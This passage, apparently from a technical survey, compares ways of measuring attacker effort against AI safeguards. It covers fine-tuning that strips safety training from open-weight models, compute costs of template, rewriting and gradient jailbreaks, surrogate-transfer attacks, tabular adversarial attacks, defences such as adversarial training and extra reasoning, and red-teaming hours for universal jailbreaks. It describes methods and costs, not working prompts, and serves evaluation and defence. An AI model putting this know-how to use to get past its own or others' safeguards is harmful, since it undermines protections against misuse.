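| Supervised, lowest rate | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| Supervised, 10 times that rate | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, 50 times that rate | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

Whether 4,000 examples and 1.5 GPU-hours are enough for a supervised attack depends on the learning rate and the attacker's goal. The highest rate works best if the attacker only wants a model that rarely refuses, but it leaves the model worse at answering difficult questions correctly than it was before the attack.

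Reinforcement learning largely avoided this trade-off with almost the same compute. It also got past defences built for supervised attacks, two of which reduced the attacked models' harmfulness by only 2.7% and 10.1%, compared with 52.4% for the defence that Feng and colleagues designed against reinforcement learning. A budget in GPU-hours therefore means little unless the tester also reports which methods they tried.

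Hossain and colleagues built their benchmark around this problem. They attacked 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering and ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, or 360 per model, to search for the best settings. From each search, they kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search could select models too damaged to be useful. For example, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test.

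With the limit in place, every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one. Tamirisa and colleagues had called TAR the first method robust under the rigorous tests they considered. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier findings, by Qi and colleagues among others, that TAR struggled against fine-tuning.

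Hossain and colleagues also adjusted two defences to resist a deliberately weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. Against this attack, a defence called Booster reduced the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither defence got any model's score below 0.82. A developer could truthfully report that Booster protects Qwen3-8B against 64 steps of fine-tuning, but this would be irrelevant to an attacker who can run more. The 2% share is also unrealistic for a released model. Such a small share might help an attacker hide harmful examples from a provider when poisoning fine-tuning data, but an attacker who has the weights doesn't need to hide the examples.

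Developers of defences commonly exaggerate how many fine-tuning steps their defences can resist. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defences withstand several hundred when other researchers test them.

The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the defence's developers, and all the main fine-tuning attacks used one learning rate. There is some reason to expect the result to hold at other rates, since a higher rate cannot recover knowledge that the model never had. But a higher rate might help the model learn faster from the attacker's texts, and four runs at a single rate cannot rule that out.

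Searching for good settings adds to the compute an attacker needs. At the 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours that Feng and colleagues report per attack, 40 trials would take between 40 and 73 GPU-hours. That is still far below the 500 for instruction tuning, but it is 40 times the figure in a table that lists only single successful runs. Henderson and colleagues' C includes this search. An attacker who copies published settings avoids it, and one who downloads an already modified model needs no training.

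Wang and colleagues propose a defence that would make the attacker's budget matter less. They train the model so that any change that makes it more harmful also makes it less capable in general. They report that weak attacks leave the model harmless and strong ones severely damage its general ability. Hossain and colleagues did not test this defence, but they tested SDD, which is also meant to degrade a model under harmful fine-tuning. On two models with SDD, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level, even though the search kept only results in which the model retained its general ability. Independent tests with a similar search would show whether Wang and colleagues' defence does better.

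### OpenAI's own laboratory as the attacker

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, a danger level in the company's own safety framework, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model could not reach that level, "even with robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack".

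The description compares the attacker's strength to a company's instead of measuring it in training steps or GPU-hours. One advantage is that experts who can choose their own methods and settings are less likely to miss a successful attack than a test with a fixed learning rate. Few attackers have better tools or more skill than OpenAI, so its failure to reach the threshold is evidence that weaker attackers would fail too.

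But nobody can compare this attacker's resources with a budget. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes the work at greater length, but O'Brien and colleagues note that it doesn't report the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps. Other developers therefore can't run an equally strong test on their own models. The meaning of "field-leading" also changes as training methods improve, while the released weights stay the same.

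OpenAI also compared gpt-oss-120b with models attackers could already get elsewhere. On most of its biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the same level. Henderson and colleagues make the same kind of comparison, but with a random model instead of a rival one. Comparing against a rival can greatly change the estimate of what an attacker needs. If a defence raises the compute needed to fine-tune one release to 1,000 GPU-hours, an attacker can still use a comparable undefended model that takes 2 GPU-hours to fine-tune.

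## Computation as a common unit

A query count leaves out the computation behind each query, as exact extraction showed. Counting arithmetic operations puts different attacks on one scale. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for this measure for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its safety training taught it to refuse. Jailbreak studies usually report how many requests succeed within a fixed number of attempts. When only attempts are counted, ten ready-made prompts count as the same effort as ten prompts that took as much computation to construct as 1,300 runs of the model.

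### Estimating the number of operations

Running a model on a piece of text is called a forward pass. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the cost is about

C_forward ≈ 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 250 tokens performs about 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs (1 TFLOP is 10^12 operations). Some attacks also need a backward pass, which calculates how small changes to the input would change the output. It costs about twice as much as a forward pass.

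The formula assumes the model stores its computations for earlier tokens instead of repeating them for each new one. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this storage when comparing attacks under a fixed FLOP budget. Otherwise, a poorly written program would make an attack look harder than it is.

A FLOP count does not depend on the chip, unlike the GPU-hours that researchers report for fine-tuning. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the choice of processor and software can change an attack's running time by orders of magnitude without changing its difficulty. Anyone who knows the attacker's hardware can convert operations into hours, electricity or dollars, though the DES machine showed how much the result depends on that hardware.

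### Compute needed for a 50% success rate

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three types of jailbreak on ten models with published weights. The template attack puts the request into one of eight ready-made framings. The rewriting attack has another language model reword the request after each refusal. The gradient attack uses the target's weights to search for text to append to the request. Each attack had up to ten steps, and after every step a separate judge model with 8 billion parameters classified the answer as harmful or not. The main tests used 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and ten random seeds.

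A template step requires one forward pass through the target model and one through the judge. A rewriting step adds a pass through the rewriting model. A gradient step adds 128 passes to compare candidate texts, plus a gradient calculation that Ehghaghi and colleagues count as three more passes.

One approach is to plot risk, defined as the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, against the average number of operations used per request. Suppose an attack uses 10 TFLOPs per step and an analyst tries it on four requests. It succeeds on one at step 1, another at step 2 and a third at step 4, but never on the fourth.

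| Steps allowed | Average compute per request | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 TFLOPs | 25% |
| 2 | 17.5 TFLOPs | 50% |
| 3 | 22.5 TFLOPs | 50% |
| 4 | 27.5 TFLOPs | 75% |

The average rises by less than 10 TFLOPs a step because the attack stops once a request has succeeded. These four points form the risk-compute curve. The compute to 50% risk is 17.5 TFLOPs, the average at the first point where at least half of the requests have succeeded. This average includes the operations used on requests that failed. If an attack never reaches 50% within its allowed steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the compute to 50% risk as infinite.

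They also calculate an average efficiency, which is the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute. In the example this gives 0.31, the average risk along the curve. But the published values are in risk per TFLOP, so the calculation seems to divide by compute again. A high value means an attack succeeds often with little compute.

The next table gives their results for two of the attacks on HarmBench. Tulu 3 is a family of models whose developers published a version from each training stage.

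| Target | Template attack: TFLOPs to 50% risk | Template attack: success after ten steps | Gradient attack: TFLOPs to 50% risk | Gradient attack: success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.4 | 98% | 173.7 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, pretrained only | 9.2 | 100% | 59.3 | 100% |
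| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 | 50% | Not reached | 31% |
| Tulu 3 after preference training | 40.9 | 67% | 521.2 | 52% |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 90% | 503.6 | 54% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.2 | 86% | Not reached | 36% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 83% | 189.0 | 67% |

From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the template attack's success rate after ten steps falls only from 99% to 94%, but the compute it needs to reach 50% risk rises 2.8-fold. For the gradient attack, that compute rises 20-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size protects well against attacks that need a lot of computation and poorly against those that need little.

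Measuring compute also shows differences between attacks that look equal by success rate. All three attacks succeeded on every request against the pretrained Tulu model, but the gradient attack needed 6.4 times as much compute as the template attack to reach a 50% success rate. Against the supervised fine-tuned version, neither the gradient attack nor the rewriting attack reached 50%, but the rewriting attack's average efficiency was seven times that of the gradient attack.

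"Not reached" means not reached within the ten steps allowed, which is very few for a gradient attack. Other researchers allow 128 steps for the same type of attack. A model with an infinite value in this table might therefore have a finite one in a longer test.

One figure per model also hides differences between requests. For the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, the compute needed for 50% risk varied about fivefold between categories of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime. A threat model for an attacker with a particular goal needs the figure for that goal.

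### Model size, the judge and a discrepancy

A larger model needs more operations per forward pass, whether or not it is harder to attack. If an attack took the same number of steps to succeed against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion, running the larger target would still take 14 times as much compute.

The formulas can separate the effect of model size on the computation per step from the effect of the number of steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues report average lengths of about 180–320 tokens for answers, 1,800–2,200 for the judge's input and 80–120 for the text that the gradient attack optimises. At the midpoints of these ranges, a gradient step takes about 45 TFLOPs against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 219 against the largest, nearly a fivefold increase. The rest of the 20-fold increase, a factor of about four, arises because the attack needs more steps against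 the larger model.

For the template attack, nearly all of the 2.8-fold increase in compute must come from extra steps, because each step takes only a tenth more compute against the larger model. The judge uses 32 TFLOPs per step whatever the target, while the smaller target uses 0.25 and the larger uses 3.5. The success rate after ten steps doesn't show the extra steps, but the average number of steps would have shown them without any FLOP accounting.

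Counting the judge's computation is debatable. An automated attack may need a judge, but a person who wants a single answer can read it to see whether it is useful. Without the judge, a template attempt against the smallest model would use less than a hundredth as much computation.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* divides FLOPs by the number of parameters to account for size when comparing different models. Comparing versions of one model also avoids differences in size. For Tulu 3, the compute the template attack needed to reach 50% risk halved between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, although a forward pass took the same amount of compute. Extra safety training for Qwen3 slightly raised the compute needed for the template attack, but lowered it for the gradient attack from beyond the test's range to 189 TFLOPs.

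The published totals do not match the formulas. For a target with 8 billion parameters, the candidate texts and gradient calculation in one step take about 210 TFLOPs, and the whole step takes about 246. But the table lists only 59.3 TFLOPs for the gradient attack on the pretrained Tulu model. A template step against the same model should take 36 TFLOPs, but the table lists 9.2. Early stopping can't explain these gaps, because the formulas count at least one full step for every request.

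In both cases the table's figure is about a quarter of the calculated one, and neither the paper nor its appendices explain why. English text has about four characters per token, so the published lengths may be counts of characters, although Ehghaghi and colleagues call them exact token counts. The appendix gives this guess some support because the judge's input is limited there to 2,500 characters plus fixed instructions, which would normally come to about 1,000 tokens rather than 1,800 to 2,200. If all entries differ by the same factor, the comparisons between models still hold. Comparisons of the totals with an attacker's budget could be off by a factor of about four.

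An error of that size would hardly affect whether these attacks are feasible. The gradient attack took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for all 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request on one GPU. Even the student's laptop from the first section, at 10^11 operations a second, could perform 521 TFLOPs in an hour and a half, or four times as many in six hours. The measure is similar to a cryptographer's work factor for the best known attack, but the work here is so small that computation is unlikely to be what limits an attacker, who is more likely to lack access to the weights.

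### Who performs the operations

When the target is a hosted model, the provider runs its forward passes. An attacker who sends ready-made prompts and reads the answers performs almost no computation, however many FLOPs the attack takes in total. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* calls FLOPs a reasonable proxy for the cost of running hosted models, but the attacker pays the provider's price, which may be much higher or lower than that cost. In the rewriting attack, the attacker may have to run the rewriting model, but the provider still runs the target.

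A gradient attack needs the model's weights, so an attacker who lacks the target's weights has to search on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then send the result to the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as the surrogate and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as the target. The attack succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose quickly over the first few steps on the surrogate and then levelled off, so it was little higher after ten steps than after a few.

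A search step on a model with 0.5 billion parameters takes a sixteenth as much compute as one on a model with 8 billion. Searching on the smaller model also has a lower success rate, and more compute for the same search does not appear to make up for it. The paper's description of the set-up lists an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model as the surrogate, which would remove the saving, but the results refer to the small Qwen model throughout.

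If an attacker finds a text that gets many requests past the safety training, the computation used to find it is spread over all of them. The measure "compute to 50% risk" instead counts a separate search for each request.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models, separates the computation used to find a prompt from the computation used to obtain harmful answers with it. It records forward passes, elapsed time and FLOPs for each. Some attacks search very little and send huge numbers of slightly altered prompts until one works, which suits an attacker with a large query allowance and no processors. A gradient attack searches much more and sends few prompts, so an attacker with plenty of processors but few allowed queries would prefer it.

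The compute an attack needs can vary considerably with how the attacker divides it between searching and sampling. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, attacks that drew many answers from the target needed up to 100 times less compute to match attacks judged on the single most likely answer.

Software errors also affect measured success rates. *AdversariaLLM* reports that correcting tokenization mistakes in existing programs raised the success rate of a gradient attack by up to 28% on some models, with the model, requests and attack algorithm unchanged. Some older programs also counted successes that used token sequences no typed text could produce, which an attacker using a chat window could not have sent.

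### Adding time to the size of a change

Researchers who study altered pictures and files have traditionally measured an attacker's effort by distortion, the amount by which the input changes. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, object that this treats an attack that takes days as equal to one that takes a second. They define the budget an attack uses as

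B = distortion + θ × T

where T is the computing time and θ is the weight that the attacker gives to time. At θ = 0 the attacker cares only about distortion, as most earlier evaluations assume.

Suppose one attack changes a picture by 0.10 on some scale and takes 0.30 seconds, while another changes it by 0.17 and takes 0.05 seconds. If an attack's budget use is the size of its change plus θ times its runtime in seconds, the slower attack uses less at θ = 0 (0.10 against 0.17), and the faster one uses less at θ = 1 (0.22 against 0.40). The ranking reverses at θ = 0.28.

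Sheatsley and colleagues took well-known attacks apart and recombined their components into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran these on seven datasets and varied θ, the weight given to computation time, from 0 to 2. No attack was best at every budget. How much time affected the rankings depended on the measure of distortion. When they measured distortion by the number of changed features, such as pixels, including time changed the rankings considerably. When they used the overall size of the change, the effect of time gradually increased with θ. When they used the largest change to any one feature, time made almost no difference.

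Some attacks calculate how every feature affects every possible category, which takes a lot of computation for large inputs with many categories. Measures of distortion don't include this computation.

The formula's weakness is that the analyst has to choose θ. There is no natural way to convert seconds into distortion, so the analyst has to decide how much an extra second matters to the attacker. T also depends on the computer, and Sheatsley and colleagues used a machine with four high-end graphics processors. On a slower machine, T grows for every attack, which has the same effect as increasing θ.

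### Paying with data instead of queries

Some attackers can reduce the queries and time an attack needs by collecting more data. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues measured this in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) for models that classify rows of a table, such as hospital records. Their query attacks repeatedly adjust a record based on the target's answers. Their transfer attacks train a surrogate model on similar data, alter the record until it fools the surrogate, and then send it to the target once.

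| | Query attacks | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data besides the record to alter | None | 3,320 to 62,848 records |
| Average queries to the target | About 275 to 122,000 | 1 |
| Average time for one altered record | 518 seconds | 244 seconds |
| Success rate on two of the three datasets | 98–100% | 3–86% |

On the remaining dataset, about video quality, the query attacks succeeded in 50–83% of cases and the transfer attacks in about 50%.

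Nearly all of the transfer attack's time, 240.5 seconds, goes to training the surrogate and a model that selects which features to change. The attacker does this training once, and each altered record then takes about three seconds. At the average speeds, altering 100 records would take more than 14 hours with the query attack and nine minutes with the transfer attack. Even if only 40% of the transfer attempts succeed, the attacker would have 100 successes in about 17 minutes.

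The comparison favours the transfer attack because the attacker already has suitable data. Itzhakev and colleagues gave the surrogate as many records as they used to train the target, drawn from the same source and with the same features. An outsider may have no way to get hospital records, for example, and saving an hour of computation would not help. An attacker without the data would have to use a query attack, which is possible only if the system accepts enough queries.

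The time a query attack takes also depends heavily on the target's speed. The transfer attack takes three seconds per record, almost all of it spent on one query. At that rate, 120,000 queries would take four days, so the query attack, which averaged 518 seconds, must have had much faster queries. The difference in time between the two types of attack would be far greater against a slow hosted service.

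Itzhakev and colleagues first conclude that transfer attacks need more computing resources, since the attacker has to train and store extra models, and then conclude the opposite. They did not count operations, so only the difference in time is clear.

### Attack compute relative to defence compute

Defenders can also use computation. In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model and trains it to handle the altered inputs correctly. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) asked who gains when attackers and defenders both increase their compute. They studied models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam.

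For each model, researchers estimated the attack compute, A, needed for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent D on adversarial training. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the relationship has slope s, so A grows roughly as D^s. If s were 1, doubling D would double the compute the attacker needs. If s were 0.5, the defender would have to quadruple D to have the same effect. The slope was below 1 at every model size studied, so the attack succeeds more often when both sides double their compute.

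The comparison depends on the starting point as well as the slope. Attacking larger models took more compute, even when the same amount or less had been used to defend them. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it, though this extrapolates beyond the largest models they tested. Without adversarial training, size did not reliably protect models, and on the spam task one model was easier to attack than another with a fiftieth of its parameters.

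Howe and colleagues express much of the compute as a share of the compute used to pretrain the target model. The Pythia models, their main family, were all trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Dividing by it corrects for the extra compute needed to run a larger model. Bugs in the code that counts FLOPs can make the totals wrong. Howe and colleagues found one in their estimates and had to adjust some of their graphs by hand.

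The defender trains the model once to protect every input, while the attacker needs more compute for each new example unless one attack works on many. In one experiment, adversarial training used 0.001% of pretraining compute, and attacking a single example used roughly a hundredth to a tenth of that. Attacking between 10 and 100 separate examples would therefore take as much compute as the whole defence. An attacker who needs one spam message to get through is much better placed than one who needs thousands of different messages to get through.

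*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how the compute needed to defend a model changes with model size, N, when the attack stays fixed. The defence had to reduce the success rate of a 128-step gradient attack to 10% or less without changing the model's ordinary accuracy by more than two percentage points. The compute needed, including the search for adversarial examples, grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much defence compute. Defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

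This is compatible with Howe and colleagues' finding that adversarial training is less compute-efficient for larger models. The absolute amount of compute still rises, but more slowly than pretraining compute. Other tasks gave smaller exponents, 0.35 for film reviews and 0.40 for comparing passwords. None of these figures covers what happens if the attacker responds with more than 128 steps.

A defender can also use more compute when the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this defense on two early OpenAI reasoning models without adversarial training. More reasoning made many types of attack less successful, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. It did not help against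 some other attacks.

This defence adds computation to every query, including those of honest users. A model that writes 2,500 tokens instead of 250 uses about ten times as many operations per answer. A provider that receives a million ordinary requests for each attack must run the extra operations on all of them to stop one attacker.

If an analyst counts the target's operations as part of the attacker's computation, a FLOP-based measure will make a model that reasons for ten times as long appear harder to attack, even if exactly the same prompts succeed.

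The benefit of more reasoning also depends on the attacker's access. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller models with published weights, as long as the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker had access to the reasoning, more compute consistently made the models less robust. They warn that hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because some attacks extract it and some models use outside tools while reasoning.

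*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefit varies because extra computation helps a model follow its safety instructions only if the attacked input resembles its training data. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar to the model, so models that are already robust gain more from additional reasoning. In the experiments, less robust models also began to benefit when the researchers reduced how much the attacker could alter the input.

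## Time, skill and people

Some attacks take little computation but a lot of human attention. Someone trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards may spend a week testing different wordings on a laptop that is idle most of the time. Elapsed time is how long an attack takes from start to success. Machine time is the total time processors work on it, added up over all the processors, and person-hours are the total hours people work on it, added up over all the people.

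An attack's elapsed time, machine time and human working time can differ greatly. Matsui's attack on DES took fifty days of elapsed time and up to 600 computer-days of machine time on twelve computers. Neither figure includes the hours he spent devising the attack. Schröder and Breier reported 1,037 seconds for poisoning a road-sign classifier, which is machine time and excludes the hours of programming.

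Person-hours alone can mislead. At eight hours a day, ten people trying to get something past a filter for one day and one person trying for ten days both spend 80 person-hours, but the two efforts are not equivalent.

| | Ten people for one day | One person for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | 80 | 80 |
| 1,000 separate attempts of about five minutes each | Finished | Finished |
| Ten stages of a day each, where each stage needs the result of the one before | Only the first stage finished | Finished |
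| The 1,000 attempts, if the owner replaces the filter after a week | Finished | Not finished |

In the second row, the work divides perfectly. In the third, nine of the ten people have nothing to do. In the fourth, the single worker runs out of time even though the person-hours are the same. Skill complicates the comparison further. Ten beginners may all try the same obvious ideas, but a larger group is also more likely to include someone exceptional.

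### Points for time, skill and access

The Common Criteria are an international standard that laboratories use to evaluate the security of products such as smart cards. The evaluation manual, CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), gives a method for combining time and skill with other resources. The evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points. The total is the attack potential an attacker needs.

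| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for each further month up to the sixth, and 19 beyond that |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is impossible |
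| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A developer shares restricted knowledge with partners under a confidentiality agreement, keeps sensitive knowledge within particular teams and limits critical knowledge to a few individuals. The window of opportunity is rated easy if the attacker needs access for less than a day, moderate for less than a month and difficult for a month or more.

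A total of 0–9 points is rated Basic, 10–13 Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. If an attack that scores 21 succeeds, the evaluator concludes that the product resists only attackers rated Moderate or below, and the product fails the most demanding of the five levels of testing.

Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to block listings for counterfeit goods. One attacker is an outsider who studies the classifier through ordinary seller accounts, and the other is a former employee who knows how it was built.

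| Factor | Outsider | Former employee |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six weeks: 7 | Ten days: 2 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Six weeks of access: 10 | A few hours of access: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 20 (High) | 20 (High) |

The two attacks have equal totals but differ in other ways. Closing suspicious accounts after two weeks would stop the outsider but wouldn't affect the former employee.

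Adding the points assumes that more of one resource makes up for less of another. CCMB justifies this by noting that the factors can often replace one another, as when expertise or equipment saves time. With DES, for example, better machines shortened the search for the key. But an attacker can't always trade one resource for another. A team with experts in several fields (8), critical knowledge (11) and several kinds of bespoke equipment (9) has 28 points, which is Beyond High, but it can't carry out either attack on the marketplace if it has only one day.

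In this method, one constraint can override the points total. If the attacker's access can't last as long as the attack needs, the window of opportunity is "none" and the evaluator treats the attack as impossible. The marketplace could block the outsider this way by replacing its classifier every month, provided that what the outsider learned about the old classifier was useless against the new one. CCMB also allows the people who write a product's security requirements to specify each of an attacker's factors separately, without a total, which avoids the problem of the team with 28 points.

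The point values used to weigh time against skill are judgements. CCMB states that they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. In the table, using an expert instead of a proficient person adds three points, as much as extending an attack from one month to two, but nobody has shown that the extra expertise and the extra month are equally hard for attackers to obtain.

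The method also gives little weight to the number of people or processors. A group of proficient people gets the same skill rating as one, so an attack that takes ten of them a day scores 3 points, while an attack that takes one of them ten days scores 5. Hundreds of PCs linked over the internet count as specialised equipment and add 4 points, however long they run.

Two evaluators can reach different totals for the same simple attack. In CCMB's worked example, an attacker guesses a four-digit number at a terminal. There are 5,026 permitted numbers and the terminal accepts 60 attempts an hour, so the search takes about 42 hours on average. CCMB gives this 1 point, for an elapsed time of up to a week. But CCMB also describes access to the terminal as easy, which would add another point and make the total 2. Easy access covers only up to a day, and counting the 42 hours as moderate access instead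 would bring the total to 5. All three totals are rated Basic, but a four-point difference can be enough to move an attack from Basic to Enhanced-Basic.

The table's most obvious gap for machine learning is that it has no row for data. An evaluator could count queries under the window of opportunity, which covers how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of a device the attack uses up. Poisoned training documents don't fit there, because the poisoner may never access the finished model. A statement from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), the working group responsible for the corresponding international standards, lists a project on applying attack potential to deep learning.

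Schröder and Breier counted steps separately from seconds and hardware, but the 21 steps combine different kinds of work: 10 for what the attacker has to know, 6 for reaching the goal and 5 for aiming the attack at a particular label. Choosing a backdoor and training a classifier are both steps, though the first may take a minute and the second a day.

### RAND's five categories of attacker

Attack potential measures what an attack requires. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues describe what different attackers have available. They define five categories of attacker who might try to steal a model's weights, and specify the people, time and money each has for a single operation. These figures are upper limits, since each category covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" its description.

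| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2. Professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal tools for hacking |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure for attacks |
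| 4. Standard operations by leading state groups | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Elapsed time varies less across the categories than people or budget. If "several days" means five days and "years" means three years, time grows about 200-fold from the first category to the last, while the number of people grows 1,000-fold and the budget a million-fold. This is realistic for an attacker who can hire people but can't postpone a deadline. It also means a defence that forces every attacker to wait a year would stop the first three categories, including syndicates with a million dollars.

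The combinations make the categories easy to use, but many attackers fit none of them. A student may have a year and no money, and a rival firm may have ten million dollars but only one employee it trusts with the job. The clearest case is insiders, who have far fewer people and much less money than a syndicate. RAND still puts them in category 3 because they already have access and because defending against either takes a similar investment. Category 3 therefore reflects the defender's costs as well as the attacker's means.

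In July 2026, RAND extended the framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that developers use to improve their models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reproduced the five attacker categories with the same figures. They listed 44 ways to obtain an insight and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each would be for each category.

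The experts considered several methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and deceiving employees. These methods depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. An insight can also leak in a short conversation, whereas a thief who wants the weights has to copy large files. An attacker with any of the five budgets can therefore achieve much more when the target is an insight than when it is the weights. The ratings are opinions rather than measurements, and the categories still don't include data, queries or computation. To apply the categories to a poisoning attack, an analyst would have to work out what each attacker could obtain with the money and time in the table. For example, an amateur's $1,000 would have covered the 200,000 images in LAION-400M that Carlini and colleagues priced in 2023.

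### Hours of red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Developers of language models increasingly report how long red-teamers needed to find a weakness, or how long they tried without success. Red-teamers are often looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets the model to answer a range of forbidden questions.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a system that uses additional models to screen a model's inputs and outputs. They offered rewards to outsiders who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on the task, and none found such a jailbreak.

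That total is about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, but no participant came near that, and the average was about 16 hours. If finding a universal jailbreak takes one person 40 hours of continuous work, with each discovery leading to the next, 183 people could each spend 16 hours and all give up before finding one.

Suppose instead that every hour of work has the same small chance of success, regardless of who does it. If a jailbreak took 1,000 person-hours on average, the chance of going 3,000 hours without one would be only about 5%. The result would then be good evidence that the average is above 1,000 hours, but not that it is above 3,000.

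However, the chance varies from person to person. Suppose nine of ten testers would each need 1,000 hours and the tenth would need 20. If all ten stop after 16 hours, they will have worked 160 hours in total without success, but an attacker as good as the tenth tester would need only 20 hours. The time the best attacker needs is often what matters to a defender, because once that person publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it in minutes.

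For its next test, in February 2025, Anthropic put a revised version of the system online and invited the public to get through eight levels of questions. According to the company, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak. The system and the questions had changed, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one. But someone who had taken "over 3,000 hours" as the time needed to break this type of safeguard would have overestimated how well it would hold up in public.

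Having the same experts test several systems can reduce the effect of varying skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, comparing the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The institute also reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

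A small team's times can't show how long other attackers would need, but the comparison between models is more reliable than either time alone. If the testers are twice as fast as a typical attacker, they are probably about twice as fast on both models, so the ratio between the two times stays about the same. However, any skill they gained between the tests would have made the later model look easier to attack than it was.

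Luck is also unlikely to explain the difference. Even if each figure came from a single search, there would be only a 1 in 41 chance of the second search taking at least 40 times as long as the first, assuming both models were equally hard to attack and the chance of success per hour was constant. The remaining weakness is that two models are a small sample of safeguards, and an attacker can choose the least protected model that is good enough for the purpose.

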